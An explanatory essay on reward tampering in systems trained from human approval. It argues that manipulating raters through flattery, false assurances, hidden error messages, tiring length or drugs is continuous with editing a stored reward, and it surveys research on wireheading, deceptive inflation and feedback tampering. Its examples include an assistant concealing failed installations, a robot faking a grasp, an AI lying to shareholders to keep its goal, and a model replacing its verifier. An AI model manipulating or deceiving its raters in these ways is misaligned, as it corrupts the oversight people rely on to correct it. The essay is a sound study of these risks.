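# Human overseers as part of an AI system's reward channel, and why manipulating them counts as tampering

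## Reward, approval and tampering

Many AI systems learn from human approval. People judge what a system produces, a computer turns their judgments into a number called the reward, and training makes behavior that received a high reward more common. This can go wrong through reward tampering, in which the system gets reward that nobody meant it to have by changing the process that produces the reward. The usual examples involve machinery, such as a robot that covers its own camera or a program that overwrites its own score. But when the reward comes from human approval, people are part of the process too, and a system can change them by misleading or flattering them, or in the extreme case could drug them. Whether this is the same kind of act as hacking a sensor is partly a question of definition, but it also matters in practice because engineers have mostly designed their remedies for code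 and sensors.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is a stretch of activity such as one game. In chess, the reward can stay at zero until the last move and then be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, as determined by the rules of the game. For tasks such as writing an essay, where no set of rules determines quality, developers ask people to judge the result.

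### Training on human ratings

Asking a person to rate every attempt is impractical because human ratings are, in the words of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), "costly, slow, and inconsistent". Developers therefore collect a limited number of ratings and train a second program, the reward model, to predict how people would rate unrated outputs. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues pioneered it in 2017 on Atari games and robots, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2022 with InstructGPT.

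Developers first fine-tune a language model on demonstrations of good answers. Then raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to reproduce their picks. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. A rater can be anyone whose judgment affects the reward, such as a paid annotator, a supervisor, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up.

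The reward model learns from a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. On the right, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. If $y_1$ scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The formula has no term for quality. Training pushes $r$ toward whatever predicts the rater's choice, so if raters reliably prefer a confident answer to a correct one, confident answers will score higher.

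Some newer methods skip the reward model but still take their signal from the raters' choices. The best known is direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, as the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the common practice of treating one prompt and one answer as a whole training episode. A language model trained this way has no camera to cover and can act only through its text. During reinforcement learning, the reward model may score the answers without any human reading them. Developers then gather new human ratings of the updated model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. A system's outputs can therefore influence the human judgments used to train the reward model that later scores it.

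### Observed and intended reward

The reward process consists of all the sensors, people, records and code that turn events in the world into a reward. The observed reward is what the system receives from this process. The intended reward is what the system would receive if the process measured the task as its designers meant it to.

In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the gap between them a formal definition. They write the intended reward in a state $s$ as $\dot{R}(s)$, the observed reward as $\hat{R}(s)$, and connect them with a corruption function $C_s$:

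$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

In an uncorrupted state, the corruption function $C_s$ returns the intended reward unchanged. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ returns the maximum reward regardless of the intended reward. The paper also proves that if any corruption is possible, no policy can guarantee a shortfall in intended reward smaller than half that of the worst policy. A learner therefore needs some prior assumption about where its reward can go wrong, because it can't learn this from the observed reward alone.

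Reward gaming means getting unintended reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward process without changing that process. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark used for training in 2016, the scoring worked as written, but the system found that it could earn a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, while losing every race.

Reward tampering changes the process that produces the reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave an example from Super Mario World, a game with a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves. A learning system could in theory use the bug to give itself a higher score. They conceded at the time that such examples were "somewhat contrived". They listed four parts of the process a system might interfere with: the human feedback that trains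 the reward model, the observations the reward model uses, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the reward.

The distinction between gaming and tampering matters to them because the remedies differ. A more accurate reward model would in principle stop gaming. Tampering bypasses or alters the reward model, so accuracy may not help, and developers may instead have to protect the software, the hardware and the feedback.

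An older word for some of this is wireheading. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) traces the term to experiments in the 1950s in which Olds and Milner put an electrode into a rodent's brain to stimulate "reward" directly. Its meaning has since changed, and papers define it differently. Majha and colleagues apply it to any corruption of a system's internal structure that yields maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses it to mean rewriting the source code of the reward function, and *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. "Reward tampering" is the safer term because it covers all of these uses.

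Majha and colleagues also simulated an agent in a small grid. One tile, once visited, replaced the agent's reward with the largest number the software could safely handle, around $10^{16}$. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but they used it consistently once their planner looked far enough ahead.

### Rocks and diamonds

The standard worked example is a grid of this kind, from Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can push rocks and diamonds around, and its user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. At each time step the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. Everitt and Hutter then move the reward rule into the world that the agent can reach:

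$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each $\Theta$ parameter has its own tile on the grid and switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. At the start, $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ is +1 and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ is −1, as the user wants.

Suppose one diamond and two rocks end up in the goal area. Under the starting values, the agent gets 1 − 2 = −1 at each time step. If it has first stepped on the rock tile, $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ is +1 and the agent gets 1 + 2 = 3 for the same arrangement. So in any episode long enough for the extra reward to outweigh what the agent loses by making the detour, it maximizes reward by visiting the rock tile once, leaving the diamond tile alone, and filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. In this example, the observed reward is then 3 per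 step, while the intended reward, which still follows the user's wishes, is −1.

Nothing malfunctions here, since the count of rocks is accurate and the formula runs as written. The algorithm treats stepping on the tile like any other move. It compares the total reward along different paths, and the path across the tile has the higher total.

Everitt and Hutter divide reward tampering into three types. Flipping the tile is an example of the first, tampering with the reward function. Another type is tampering with the function's inputs, which leaves the function unchanged but feeds it false information. In their grid version, the agent does this by carrying fake images of diamonds to the goal area. The images work like pictures taped in front of its camera.

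Feedback tampering targets the human feedback from which a reward function is learned. In this version, Everitt and Hutter randomly set the user's value for rocks and for diamonds to +1 or −1, so the agent has to ask someone what the user wants. An expert reports the true values, while a fool, who is happy with anything, reports +1 for both. A naive reward model believes whichever of them the agent asked. If the agent asks the fool, everything it pushes into the goal area earns reward. If it asks the expert, everything earns reward only when the user wants both, which is one case in four if the two values are independent coin flips. In another case in four the user wants neither, and the agent can do no better than leave the goal area empty. Asking the fool is therefore never worse for observed reward and usually better.

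The agent has only chosen whom to listen to and hasn't changed the fool's mind. Other examples in the paper, most of them hypothetical, involve changing somebody's mind. One agent invents a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything. Another finds rocks easier to collect, and tells its user that people who ask for rocks "will enjoy the most luxurious comforts in the afterlife". In an example that Everitt and Hutter mark as possibly real, a social network gradually erodes a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes whatever the site serves.

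The boundaries between the types are not sharp. A 2021 revision of the paper treats feedback tampering as a form of tampering with the reward function, which is reasonable enough because changing the feedback changes the function that a program learns from it. Authors also differ on where gaming ends and tampering begins. Leike and colleagues count inputs crafted to trick a reward model as gaming, whereas Everitt and Hutter count a factory robot that sticks up colored tape to fool its reward function as tampering. That category also includes a real case with a human judge, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand so that it looked to a non-expert like a grasp. The rater's standards stayed the same, but the rater's belief about the scene was false. Whether the robot tampered or gamed depends on whether that belief is part of the reward process.

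A loose definition of tampering covers too much. *Causal Machine Learning* describes feedback tampering as "influencing users that train a learned reward model". That description fits drugging a user, but it also fits truthfully explaining to a user why a piece of work is good.

### Reward seekers and approval seekers

The agent in the grid maximizes reward by construction. A trained neural network may not. As *Clarifying wireheading terminology* points out, the reward function is not necessarily the goal of the policy that training produces. Training favors behavior that scored well, and quite different aims can lead to the same behavior. (To say that a system wants something is shorthand for what its choices steer toward across many situations. It implies nothing about feelings.)

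Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, describes the classic reward seeker as a system that chooses whatever leads to higher reward on the current training episode. If a bug let it overwrite the reward that training uses, it would do so, even if it failed its tests and the logged score stayed low. An approval seeker wants people's approval for its own sake and doesn't care about the number recorded from that approval.

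Reward seeking and approval seeking are hard to tell apart in ordinary training, because the rater's approval produces the score. The difference shows when the score no longer reflects approval. Editing the stored score satisfies a reward seeker but not an approval seeker, since nobody thinks any better of the work. If a rater likes the work but a crash erases the rating, only the approval seeker has succeeded. An approval seeker therefore has little reason to tamper with the hardware or code but a strong reason to manipulate the raters, which makes it a difficult case for any account of tampering that considers only hardware and code.

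Both are idealized types. Redwood Research reports signs of reward-seeking variants in some current models, but expects the boundaries between such motives to be blurry in practice. The motives are hard to identify even from a model's written reasoning. A common first reaction to the reasoning that OpenAI's model o3 produced late in its reinforcement learning was that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". The view in a personal comment attached to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is instead that "we can't tell what it is".

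In 2017, Everitt and colleagues noted that a program that evaluates a system may contain bugs, just as a supervisor "may be deceived or inappropriately influenced". Taken literally, this comparison leads to the thesis that when reward comes from people's approval, those people are the measuring instrument, so influencing their beliefs, moods or judgments is continuous with altering a sensor or editing a stored score. The thesis also holds that the two kinds of act can't be distinguished by the intentions of the designers, the users or the system itself.

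## How approval passes through a person before it becomes reward

When reward comes from approval, most of the steps between a piece of work and its reward happen inside a person. Suppose a coding assistant has tried to fix a bug. The program now either works or doesn't, and a rater forms a belief about which by reading the assistant's message and perhaps a log. The rater then judges that outcome by some standard of good work and clicks a score from 1 to 5. A computer stores the score, and a reward model may later be trained on it along with thousands of others.

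Let $s$ be the state of the world once the work is done, and $m$ the rater's cognitive state, which includes background beliefs, standards, mood and attention. If the stored score serves directly as the reward, the observed reward is

$$\hat{R}(s) = D\Big(V\big(J(B(O(s);\, m);\, m);\, m\big)\Big)$$

From the inside out, $O$ turns the state of the world into what the rater sees, $B$ turns that view into a belief, $J$ turns the belief into an appraisal, $V$ turns the appraisal into a reported verdict, and $D$ stores the verdict. The cognitive state appears three times because the same rater forms the belief, makes the appraisal and reports the verdict.

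If a reward model is trained on the verdicts, a training procedure $M$ computes its parameters from many stored verdicts, $\phi = M(d_1, \dots, d_n)$. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r_\phi(x, y)$. Each verdict $d_i$ still depends on the cognitive state of the person who gave it, so those states affect $\phi$.

Each stage has a rough counterpart in a machine sensor:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How a system's output can alter it | Machine counterpart |
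|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | The system's actions | The finished work | Doing the task, well or badly | The scene before the lens |
| What the rater sees | The finished work | A message, log or video | Hiding an error, blocking the view | Lens |
| What the rater believes | The view | A belief about the work | A false assurance, a true explanation | Code that interprets the image |
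| Standards applied | The belief | An appraisal | Persuading the rater that other qualities matter | Code that scores the image |
| Mood and fatigue | The same belief and standards | A harsher, kinder or more careless appraisal | Flattery, exhausting length | Calibration |
| Verdict reported | The appraisal | A click or comment | Making part of the form hard to see | Output cable |
| Record | The click | A stored score | Editing the file, adding fake ratings | Register |
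| Reward model | Many stored scores | A scoring rule | Influencing the ratings it learns from | Scoring code, learned from data |
| Number used in training | Scores and penalties | One number | Overwriting it | Final register |

A false assurance and a truthful explanation enter the process at the same stage, so knowing which stage a system acted on isn't enough to condemn the act.

### What the rater sees

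The best-known failure at the seeing stage comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the one closer to the goal. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. It accumulated about 70 hours of experience, so the person could have watched only a small fraction of it.

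The failure came in another task, with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. The robot had put its hand between the camera and a ball. A flat image loses depth, so two different states of the world produced nearly the same view:

$$O(s_{\text{hand in front of ball}}) \approx O(s_{\text{ball grasped}})$$

The problem could arise even if every later step in the chain worked correctly. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge without changing the evaluators' standards.

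The belief stage probably contributed too, since a more experienced viewer might have noticed the trick in the same footage. The robot only moved its hand, and had no way to touch the camera or talk to anyone.

Assistants that work with software have more ways to control what the user sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs programs for a user and can redirect error messages so that they never appear. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untouched system is worth 0 and a failed installation −5. If the installation fails, a user who sees the error values the outcome at −5, while a user who sees a blank log and thinks it 90% likely that nothing happened values it at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The installation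 failed in both cases, but under the standard formula for comparisons the user prefers the blank log about 99% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call the general result deceptive inflation, in which a system makes its performance look better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which a system sacrifices some actual performance to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering the output with long logs. They prove that if what the evaluator sees is fully determined by the state of the world, a system optimized for how things look will do one or both whenever it falls short of the best possible policy. Ordinary chatbot use already has the same structure, since ChatGPT reads web pages that its users never see, and the users still click thumbs up or down on the answer.

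### What happens inside the rater

A perfect view doesn't guarantee a correct belief. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an attempted mathematical proof: a rater may see every line and still be unable to say whether it is right. They model the rater's appraisal as a sum over features of the work:

$$\text{appraisal} = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon(\omega)\, R(\omega)$$

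Here $\epsilon(\omega)$ is how strongly the rater believes feature $\omega$ to be present, and $R(\omega)$ is how much the rater values it. Say a rater values working code at 10 and brevity at 2, and the assistant has written a short program that doesn't work. With correct beliefs, the appraisal is 0 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 2. A false assurance that the program works raises it to 12. Persuading the rater to value brevity at 12 has the same effect, even if the rater knows the program is broken. Running the program would correct the false belief, but the changed value would carry over to every short program the rater sees afterwards.

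The model assumes that the rater already has settled values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that raters always do. Decades of survey research show that people sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Raters may also mean different things by the same word, since a "helpful" answer can be informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that raters' preferences are probably stable where one answer is clearly better. Elsewhere the comparison with a sensor is weaker, because a sensor measures something that already exists, and the rater's preference may not. If an undecided rater judges an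 answer by a standard that the answer itself supplied, the answer hasn't displaced an earlier standard.

Raters who share the same standards can still differ in severity, much as two scales can differ by a constant offset. *Many-facet Rasch models*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, try to separate the two. With the symbols slightly changed, the version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) is

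$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k+1)}{P(\text{score } k)} = q_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of text $i$, $\rho_r$ the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$ (such as fluency), and $\tau_k$ the threshold for the next score up. A one-unit drop in severity has exactly the same effect on the odds as a one-unit rise in quality. Analysts can tell them apart when several raters score the same texts, because a lenient rater stands out from the others. But if something made every rater one unit more lenient, the formula would fit equally well with every text one unit better. Detecting the change would take some fixed point of comparison, such as ratings from before it happened.

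Raters' severity and care also drift during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labeled 200 images. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. The researchers picked that worker as an extreme case, so the example doesn't show how common such declines are. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of text and found that they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The trend was clear for two of the three, and their longest runs came in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Neither case involved manipulation. A system that gives very long answers could plausibly tire its raters in the same way, whether or not its training favored that.

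Even a sound appraisal must be reported before it can become reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that learns from a satisfaction survey and increases its user's screen magnification. The user may well want larger text, but if the change pushes some of the survey's questions out of sight, the survey result changes even though the user's opinion hasn't.

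### From the click to the reward

After the rater clicks, the rest of the chain is mechanical. Everitt and Hutter offer two hypothetical cases in which an AI interferes with the record without changing anyone's mind. In one, a robot learns from a button on its head that its user presses, and it discovers that banging its head against a wall has the same effect. In the other, an AI that runs a city according to residents' online feedback finds that it can submit the feedback itself.

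The reward model carries the raters' cognitive states forward into the reward. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that raters under sustained strain, including strain from distressing material in the rating task itself, come to favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in such a state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. If raters otherwise split evenly, the overall preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 points higher.

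Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. In the idealized case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over its rival by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the strain persists, because averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. All of this is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the size of the effect in real systems has not yet been measured.

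In the last stage, developers combine the result with other reward signals. For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its existing reward signals. How much a change in the rater affects the final reward therefore depends on the weight developers give to the rater's approval.

### One person in two roles

In a machine, the part that supplies information is separate from the part that scores it. Everitt and Hutter give the observation $O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$ and the reward function $R(\cdot\,; \Theta^R_t)$ separate parameters. Putting tape over the camera changes $\Theta^O_t$, while hacking the scoring program changes $\Theta^R_t$. An engineer can replace the camera without touching the program.

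A rater's belief about the work is the input to the appraisal, and the rater's standards are part of the appraisal function. In the nested formula, both depend on the same $m$. This explains an apparent inconsistency in how Everitt and Hutter classify their examples. They classify the robot hand as tampering with the reward function's input, because the person received a misleading picture, and the drugged user as feedback tampering, because in that case the person helps determine the reward function itself.

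A single sentence can change either the rater's input or the function that turns input into approval. The false claim "The tests passed" gives the rater a false input about one program. "You never need to check my test results" changes how the rater will form beliefs about every later program. Telling the rater the truth about the work and asking for a new verdict can show which has happened. If the approval disappears, the input was at fault, but if the rater knows the program is broken and still approves of it, the function has changed. A drug would probably alter belief, appraisal and reporting all at once, and no technician can replace one of them and keep the others.

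Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world in which both kinds of change are physical. The reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push either. If it moves the block that marks the value, the reading is wrong until the next update puts the block back. If it moves the block that marks zero, every later reading is wrong as well. The first case corresponds to a person whose feedback is briefly wrong, and the second to a person whose preferences have changed permanently. Kumar and colleagues also point out that altering a function is equivalent to altering its output at every step, provided the observed feedback is identical. This is true for the learning algorithm, which receives only the number, but anyone repairing the damage still needs to know which block moved.

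### When a system can change its rater

To change a rater in a way that affects its own reward, a system needs its output to reach the rater before a verdict that counts in its training. It also needs a rater who can change. Lang and colleagues leave that out by assuming a stateless human, whose beliefs are a fixed function of what appears on the screen. A system in their model can only exploit what the rater is already like. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, make the opposite assumption. In their model the rater's internal state depends on the whole interaction so far, which in simplified form is

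$$m_{t+1} = w(m_t, s_t, a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action and $w$ may involve chance. The rater's satisfaction depends on this state, and the feedback is a noisy report of the satisfaction. Since the goal of learning in their model is to maximize total satisfaction, putting the rater in a good mood counts as success just as doing good work does.

*Live ratings* leave every step from approval to reward open to influence. In OpenAI's robot experiments, the evaluator kept choosing between clips while the robot trained, so the robot's behavior could influence the judgments that shaped its later behavior. The risk was small because a robot arm in silent clips has few ways to influence an evaluator. As Kumar and colleagues note, tampering is harder to avoid when the task itself requires talking to the supervisor. The length of the training episode also matters. If each episode is one prompt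 and one answer, training rewards an answer only for its own rating, even if the answer also makes the rater more lenient toward later ones.

*End users* are the raters most exposed to the system's influence. A user may talk to the same system for months and rate it mid-conversation, after it has already affected the user's mood and beliefs. If an episode covers a whole conversation, a thumbs-up on the tenth reply can reward flattery in the first. Users can also help train a system's next version on the same day that the current version influences them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described in 2026 how it turns users' interactions with the current version into reward signals and produces a new version every five hours.

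A reward model that predicts users' reactions accurately doesn't protect those users from manipulation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model learned to predict how often users would give an answer a "Love Reaction", a one-click sign of approval. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. That means the model predicts clicks well, but the correlation can't be used to tell whether users click because the answers improved or because they themselves changed. The paper also warns that the score used alone would mainly capture positive tone.

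*A frozen reward model* prevents the system from raising its reward by influencing people. Once developers have collected the ratings and fixed $\phi$, nothing the system writes can change those ratings. The system can still exploit flaws in how people rated, which is reward gaming. If they were tired and skimmed, for example, answers that look good to someone skimming will score well. The system may also learn to write very persuasive text because such text won the old comparisons, and that text can sway readers even though the training reward no longer depends on them. The freeze lasts only until developers collect new ratings, which may come from people who have been using the previous version.

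*An AI judge* is a language model that scores answers in the person's place. The nearest thing it has to a cognitive state is its trained weights and the text it is given. The weights stay fixed while it judges, so it doesn't tire, and it starts each judgment afresh unless developers let it keep notes. An answer can still sway the judgment it appears in, for example by asserting that the tests passed. The judge also has its own exploitable quirks. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva, 2026) compared nine language models with human raters of hate speech and found that the models differed systematically in severity, in how they used the rating scale and in how much the order of the questions affected them. If developers later retrain the judge on new human ratings, influence on those raters can again affect the reward, this time through the judge's weights.

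## The argument that influencing the rater is tampering

Two texts from 2016 already treat the person who judges a system as someone the system might influence to get a better result. In *User maximization*, from March, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) warned that if the quantity an AI maximizes includes an interaction with its user, the designers have "told the AI to optimize the user". His example is an AI that picks whatever policy makes it most likely that the user's instructions get carried out. If the instructions are fixed in advance, the AI can only get better at following them. If they are a variable inside the formula, the AI can also get the user to ask for something easier. If it succeeds at 60% of hard requests and 95% of easy ones, talking the user into an easy request raises its chance of success by 35 percentage points, without involving any sensor or stored reward.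 In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky generalizes that any system whose goal involves steps that interact with people has, by default, a reason to influence them.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) raised the same worry in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, starting from the hardware that computes reward. Something physical has to compute every reward, even the score in a board game, and a system with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it. They were especially concerned about having a human "in the reward loop", because the system then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when there are no messes. It might disable its own vision, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones. They list hiding from people alongside disabling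 vision and don't comment on the difference.

The formal models of the time mostly left out corruption of the person giving the reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a principal, such as a chess judge, emits an "inner reward", which a delusion function similar to the corruption function $C_s$ of 2017 can then distort. The inner reward is by definition the true value of the state, and all corruption happens after the judge emits it, so the model has no natural way to represent a judge whom the agent has charmed into calling a loss a win.

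In 2019 Everitt and Hutter closed this gap by classifying deceit as a form of reward tampering. Their 2021 revision applies the idea to a hypothesis from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes. If that is true and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, then on Everitt and Hutter's account these algorithms already tamper with their reward process.

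Others adopted the wider usage. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes feedback tampering as an agent manipulating a human into giving it more positive feedback, and says language can be a convincing medium for this. In *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, a pessimist calls both wanting reward itself and forcing people to hand it over "something like wireheading". The narrower usage is still common. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, reserves "reward tampering" for directly modifying the mechanism that computes the reward or the check. Its example is a model that replaces the function meant to verify its answers with one that always passes.

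### The premises

None of these texts sets the argument out in full. In the terms used so far, it runs like this:

1. The reward process is everything that turns what happened in the world into the observed reward.
2. When reward comes from approval, the rater's cognitive state is part of that process.
3. A system's outputs can change the rater's cognitive state.
4. Some of these changes bring the system reward that nobody intended it to have.
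5. Getting unintended reward by changing the reward process is reward tampering.

A system that gets unintended reward by changing what a rater believes, feels or values has therefore tampered with its reward, in the same sense as one that edits a stored score.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute must be about the premises. Premises 1 and 5 are definitions. Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims, and they are hard to deny if they are read as claims about what can happen. As Kumar and colleagues point out, standard reinforcement learning assumes that the system cannot influence its feedback, but in practice the system and its feedback mechanism are parts of the same causally connected world. Experiments are needed to find out how often systems actually change their raters.

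The remaining premise, premise 2, involves a choice about where to draw the boundary. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) draws it elsewhere. In its experiments, the "true feedback" is the feedback function's output, and the "observed feedback" is what the agent later reads from a physical register. An episode counts as tampering if the two ever differ by more than a fixed threshold. If a person replaced the feedback function, that person's verdict would be the true feedback however the system had obtained it, so flattery would not count as tampering.

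A description of the environment's states, actions and transitions doesn't settle which of these boundaries to use. Everitt and Hutter concede that their own definition depends on how one interprets part of the environment as a reward function. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the tiles that set the reward rule count as part of the reward function only if someone declares that to be their purpose.

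The best reason to count the rater as part of the process is that developers usually use the rater's verdict to measure the work. A developer who asks people whether a program runs, for example, cares about the program. In some tasks, such as writing jokes to make a particular audience laugh, the verdict is close to being the goal. Premise 2 looks odd for these tasks, since a change in the audience's mood is much of what the developer wants. So the argument holds when raters are there to measure the work, but it weakens the more their reactions are themselves the goal.

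### The causal-path test

A causal influence diagram draws an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with a solid arrow wherever one thing can affect another. In Everitt and Hutter's definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. On the diagram, that requires a chain of arrows from a decision through the event to a reward. The agent can't have the goal without such a chain, but a chain shows only that the goal is possible, because an arrow only means that one thing can depend on another.

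With $A$ for an action, $S$ for the state of the world, $D$ for the feedback people give and $R$ for the reward, two chains matter here:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to D_2 \to R_2$$

An agent can raise the score a reward rule gives it by changing the world, for example by pushing a diamond into the goal area. It can also change the feedback from which the rule is learned, so that the same world earns more reward. Everitt and Hutter want agents to pursue reward only in the first way because, they reason, users care about the state of the world and rarely care directly about the reward rule.

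*An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs* adds a node to the diagram for what the human currently believes and wants, and lets the agent's actions change it. A chain then runs from action to belief to reward rule to reward, and the essay calls unintended changes along it "belief tampering". According to the essay, the extra node may be redundant, since the older diagram already lets actions affect the reward rule by any route, but it helps show when a system has a reason to lie. In the essay's example, an AI runs a company whose shareholders want only profit. If they learned how much the company contributes to global warming, they would change the AI's goal, so an AI trying to keep its current goal has reason to feed them false emissions data to stop them from changing their minds.

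The test is clean when a learned rule scores the world and the feedback only trains the rule. It gets muddier when a person scores each piece of work directly, because every route to reward then goes through the person:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{better work:}\quad & A \to \text{work} \to \text{view} \to \text{belief} \to \text{verdict} \to R\\
\text{flattery:}\quad & A \to \text{mood} \to \text{verdict} \to R\\
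\text{explanation:}\quad & A \to \text{belief} \to \text{verdict} \to R
\end{aligned}$$

One can repair the test by asking whether the system raised the verdict by changing the work. This version correctly counts flattery as tampering, along with every other case the argument is meant to cover. But it also counts a truthful explanation of a program, which almost nobody would call tampering, because the explanation leaves the program unchanged.

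Another difficulty is that users care about their own beliefs and moods, whereas they may rarely care about a reward parameter for its own sake. A tutoring system is supposed to change what a student believes, and the student may be the one who clicks the thumbs-up. In that case, changing the rater's beliefs is the task itself, so the two chains share a node. The diagram can show that influence passes through a person's beliefs, but someone still has to decide which changes to those beliefs are part of the task.

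### From forged ratings to honest explanation

The argument's other support is a series of cases, each similar to the next. Most of them, from an AI that submits its own ratings to one that asks a loaded question, come from Everitt and Hutter's 2019 examples of feedback tampering. The false assurance, flattery and honest explanation are not among those examples and have been added to the series.

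| Act | What the system changes | What remains of the rater's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting its own ratings | The record | Nothing; the rater plays no part |
| Pressing the feedback button itself | The signal | Nothing, though the signal looks like the rater's |
| Giving people a drug that makes them approve | Mood, standards and attention together | A verdict, but the same one for any work |
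| Creating false memories | Beliefs about the past | The rater's own standards, applied to events that never happened |
| Planting news | Beliefs about the world | Standards intact, and other sources to compare |
| Giving a false assurance | One belief about the work | Standards intact, and a claim the rater could check |
| Asking a loaded question | What comes to mind | Facts and standards intact, if the rater notices the slant |
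| Flattery | Mood | Facts and standards intact, applied more kindly |
| Honest explanation | One belief about the work | Everything, now better informed |

The series is a problem for anyone who treats the skull as the boundary of tampering. If the drug counts as tampering because it raises the rater's verdict while the work stays the same, then so do false memories, planted news, and each later case down to the honest explanation. Anyone who wants to exclude the later cases has to identify a step where something relevant changes. That change can't be whether the system touched a machine, because then the drug wouldn't count as tampering either.

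Even a loaded question, which seems like one of the mildest ways to influence a rater, can badly affect what a system learns to do. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while also maximizing it, and calls the learning process riggable if the agent can push it toward a reward function it prefers. When the process is riggable, an agent may choose a policy that is certain to do worse than another available policy by every reward function it is considering.

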